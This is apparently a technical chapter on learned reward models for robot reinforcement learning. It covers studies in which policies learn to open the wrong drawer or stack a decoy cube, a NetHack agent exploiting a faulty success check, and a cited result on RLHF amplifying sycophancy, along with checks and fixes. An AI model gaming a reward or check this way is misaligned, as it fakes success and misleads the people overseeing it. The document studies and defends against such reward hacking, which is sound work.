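An agent trained on this reward alone explored, fought monsters and survived for longer, and it got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The task reward looked harmless alone because an agent trained only on it never found a way to earn it.

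Hallucinating the Oracle takes considerable skill, because the agent has to survive for thousands of turns before it meets a yellow mold, and later has to stand beside another monster without attacking it. The agent learned to survive and fight from the language model's reward, and the task reward gave it a reason to exploit the faulty check by hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues call this effect of combining the two rewards *misalignment by composition*.

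The result depended on small details. With a slightly reworded prompt for Llama 2, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Changing the success check is a more dependable fix. When Klissarov and colleagues counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, it still did well, though it succeeded less often. Testing the two rewards separately would not have revealed the problem, since neither alone produced the behaviour.

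### Choosing a judge

For a kitchen robot with a few fixed commands, a general VLM with a carefully tested question and a high threshold is a sensible start. With many commands, a dedicated model is probably better, especially after training on the robot's own attempts. *Robometer*'s τ on a separate set of robot failures rose from 0.44 to about 0.79 after fine-tuning on 11,000 attempts, while an ordinary VLM fine-tuned the same way reached only 0.07.

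| Design | Data it needs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | None, or matching clips and sentences for fine-tuning | Accepts negated commands, half-finished tasks and steps in the wrong order |
| Question to a general VLM | None, or a few labelled demonstrations per task to improve the question | Reports success too early, such as when the robot has only picked the object up |
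| Dedicated reward model | 45,000 to over a million recordings to build, none to reuse | Rewards the wrong object; gives higher scores as time passes; may fail in unfamiliar settings |
| Language model's preferences over messages | Recordings of play with text messages | Misses events that produce no message; can help an agent exploit a faulty task reward |

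## Testing a reward before and during training

Designers usually test whether a learned reward scores successful attempts above failed ones, and whether the policy succeeds more often after training on it. *Robometer* reports both kinds of result. The success rate alone would expose some bad rewards, such as the VLM that gave Gumbsch and colleagues' policy increasing reward while real success stayed at zero. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) reports another case, in which training with the standard Robometer model lowered a real arm's success at stacking cups from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer estimated progress at about 0.5 before any cup had moved.

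But a reward can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The simulator measures both distances, so these labels don't depend on the reward model.

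The arm used a diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into a movement by removing noise in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with PPO on 5,040 attempts per run. In some runs, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight camera frames. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

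| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in every Robometer run, while the 1.6-point change in the control runs was within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

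Robometer's published recipe can also let a robot stop losing points sooner by opening the wrong drawer than by opening the right one. The recipe subtracts up to 1 point per step, less if the predicted progress is high, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it did so about 60 steps earlier on average in the wrong-object failures.

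A designer who tracked only success would have seen the Robometer policy improve from 17% to 27%. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully. In a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly changed attempts that had already been failing, so success could rise even as the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

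The problem also appeared on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, over 120 trials per condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction is clear but the size is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but this increase is within the margin of error. The trials are therefore good evidence that wrong-object failures increased, but weaker evidence that success did.

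### Why accuracy hides the problem

The *AUROC*, a common measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

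As Luo and colleagues show, the overall figure is an average of the separate AUROCs for the two kinds of failure. With $n_W$ wrong-object failures and $n_N$ other failures, it is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_W\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + n_N\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{n_W + n_N}$$

Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against the 72 wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the 352 other failures, so its overall AUROC was (72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914)/424 = 0.850. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success. A designer should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of failure.

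Luo and colleagues traced the error by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so Robometer uses the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it doesn't reliably identify which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher in this test.

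### Which outcomes training makes more common

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. The reason comes from the mathematics of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

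Here τ is one complete attempt and π(τ) is its probability. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on attempts that used to be rare. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This means that the derivative with respect to π(τ) must equal the same constant μ for every attempt:

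$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each attempt's original probability by a weight that grows with its reward. For an outcome *c*, such as opening the wrong drawer, adding up the attempts gives

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]} \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

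The approximation holds for large β, where an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is higher than the mean over the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, it competes with all attempts, most of which are failures with low scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs.

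The drawer data allow a rough calculation. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt with the same outcome gets the same reward:

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Reward | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
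| Weight, $e^{r/0.5}$ | 3.60 | 3.39 | 1.43 |
| Share × weight | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Predicted share after training | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Measured share after training | 27% | 25% | 48% |

The close match is partly luck, since β = 0.5 is only an illustrative value. The simplification also leaves out the spread of rewards within each outcome and any new behaviour that training creates. It predicts that successes grow slightly faster than wrong-object failures, but the opposite happened. Luo and colleagues' fuller calculation used each attempt's own reward and a β that matched the measured gain in reward. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Across eight runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2, so reweighting doesn't seem to explain the whole rise in wrong-object failures. Their PPO training limited the size of each update instead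 of subtracting this penalty, so the formula describes it only approximately.

Stronger optimisation would at first make wrong-object failures more common. In the simplified calculation, lowering β to 0.11 gives 59% successes, 37% wrong-object failures and 4% other failures. Wrong-object failures stop increasing only around this point, when almost no low-scoring attempts remain to replace.

When β is small, rare high scores can also matter more than the mean. Suppose a tenth of wrong-object failures score 1 and the rest score 0.1. Their mean is 0.19, below the average for all attempts. But with β = 0.1, their average weight is about 2,200, compared with 600 for a success that scores 0.64. Training can then replace successes with wrong-object failures. This happened when Luo and colleagues restricted the drawer policy to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run with GRPO, wrong-object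 failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, a decline that tracking the success rate would have revealed.

### A check before training

The reweighting rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
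3. Score every attempt with the reward under consideration.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If the wrong-object mean is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with the 5,040 in one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label a few hundred videos by hand.

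Choosing the right comparison takes some judgement. In a second task, a simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes barely changed where it reached. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, and the right comparison was with successes rather than with all attempts. These are the results for all nine studies:

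| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14%, 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17%, 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14%, 16% |
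| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20%, 0% |

Luo and colleagues compared each learned reward with the simulator's true signal. All nine of their predictions held, and they made seven of them before training. The stacking results are the most convincing, because with the near-red decoy, swapping the cubes' positions was enough to reverse both the prediction and the outcome. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was in that position, the robot learned to stack the decoy.

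The same studies show that the prediction depends on which comparison is used. In all three stacking studies with ordinary Robometer scores, wrong-object stacks scored above the average of all attempts. The comparison used for drawers would therefore have predicted an increase in all three, and it would have been wrong in two. Before choosing a comparison, a designer should swap the objects and see whether the robot follows the object or the position.

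Training on several scenes together can also change the prediction. With the target first and a near-red decoy, Robometer scored the decoy's position higher. But the policy chose one position for both decoy colours, and with both colours in the same training run, the combined scores favoured the target. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) raises a similar issue for language models. All prompts share the model's parameters, and training often uses little or no KL penalty, so a calculation that treats each prompt separately may give the wrong prediction.

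Nine correct predictions on two tasks are encouraging, but they aren't nine independent tests because the studies share robots, scenes and reward models. The check also covers only failures that someone labeled.

### Changing a reward that fails the check

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, their program restores the recorded state for each of the eight frames, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its initial position, and renders the frame again. Robometer scores the new frames with the same instruction. In the kitchen, if the robot shelves the blue cup instead of the red one, the new images show both cups still on the table, so the mistake receives little reward.

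Training on this *re-rendered reward* raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's true measurement. In the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, against 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

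The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects each command names. With that information, a designer could often write a direct check for success instead. The method is more useful when success is hard to define in code, as with "fold the towel neatly". Re-rendering hides side effects, so damage needs a separate penalty. For example, the program puts a knocked-over cup back before rendering the scene for Robometer.

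Three simpler fixes failed. With gentler optimisation, wrong-object failures rose more slowly, but they still rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made most wrong-object failures score higher than successes. Giving no reward whenever an object not named in the command moved more than 1 mm was too strict, since 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

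A classifier trained on 384 attempts labelled by outcome did work as a reward in the second drawer layout. Using its estimated probability of success as the reward raised the success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

Another option is to retrain the reward model on failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm, the policy's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 40% of trials after training with the standard Robometer model, and in 60% to 73% after training with models retrained on each source. Operator-guided failures gave the best average, but the cheaper human videos and simulations came close, and each result comes from only 20 trials per task. Scores on recorded attempts only loosely predicted which reward would train the best policy.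 To fix the drawer problem, the new data should include the right action on the wrong object, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

### When a reward can be hacked at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some two policies, π and π′, get opposite rankings:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

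In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each cleaned room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though cleaning those two is worth more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room.

A reward that counts only the attic becomes hackable if the robot can choose its actions at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for worlds with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives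 every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so two rewards with different weights will rank some pair of similar policies differently.

For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the true reward, as long as it may treat some of them as equally good and the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the second condition, which was previously missing.

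Neural policies choose actions probabilistically, so almost any imperfect reward is hackable in this sense. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the bad policy. For a particular robot, the check on its starting policy is more informative because it predicts which failures training will make more common.

More capable agents tend to exploit errors in a reward more effectively. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards, and in five cases a higher training reward came with a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. For example, when rewarded for average traffic speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Agents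 exploited faulty rewards even when these were strongly correlated with the true rewards, so a high correlation early in training isn't enough to trust a reward.

A reward model with low prediction error can still produce a policy with high regret, according to a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that Luo and colleagues cite. Suppose a model scores 99.9% of recorded attempts correctly, but the other 0.1% use a trick that fails the task and still gets a score of 1. The model's average error is tiny, but a policy that learns to rely on the trick will fail every time.

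Accuracy also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models train slowly when the reward barely varies among the outputs the starting policy is likely to produce. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum about ten times as long. For example, a robot's reward might give 1 for a perfect placement and between 0.10 and 0.11 for everything the policy can currently do. It could rank every attempt correctly and still be nearly useless at first.

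How accurate a reward must be also depends on how it is used. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several finished attempts only requires the reward to rank them correctly, while training lets the policy search for the reward's mistakes.

### A checklist for monitoring a run

1. Before training, list the failures that matter. For the kitchen robot, these include the wrong cup, the wrong shelf, a cup that falls off again, and an arm that makes the right movement without moving the cup. Liang and colleagues test reward models on failures like these.

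2. Run the pre-training check for each kind of failure, and watch the highest-scoring attempts as well. In the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

3. Set aside test scenes and run every checkpoint on them. A person or simulator should label the outcomes without using the reward model's score. Detecting a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% takes about 200 attempts before training and 200 after, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An earlier physical test by Luo and colleagues had only 40 trials per policy, and an increase from 22.5% to 37.5% was inconclusive.

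4. Plot the rate of each failure next to the success rate. Count unwanted effects in successful attempts too, since a robot can open the middle drawer and the upper one. With Robometer as the reward, the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points, more than the rise in wrong-object failures alone.

5. Track how many failed attempts receive a high reward, such as a score above 0.5. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses related measures for models that answer questions about images, including the gap between the reward and a trusted evaluation.

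6. Don't rely on the policy's distance from its starting point as an alarm. In the drawer task, policies trained on Robometer and on the true measurement moved about equally far, but only the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer much more often. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and every detector they reported performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

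7. Repeat the pre-training check on later checkpoints, because the average score changes as the policy improves. Include swapped commands.

8. Decide in advance what increase in wrong-object failures will stop the run, even if success is still rising. If training reaches that limit, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward before continuing.
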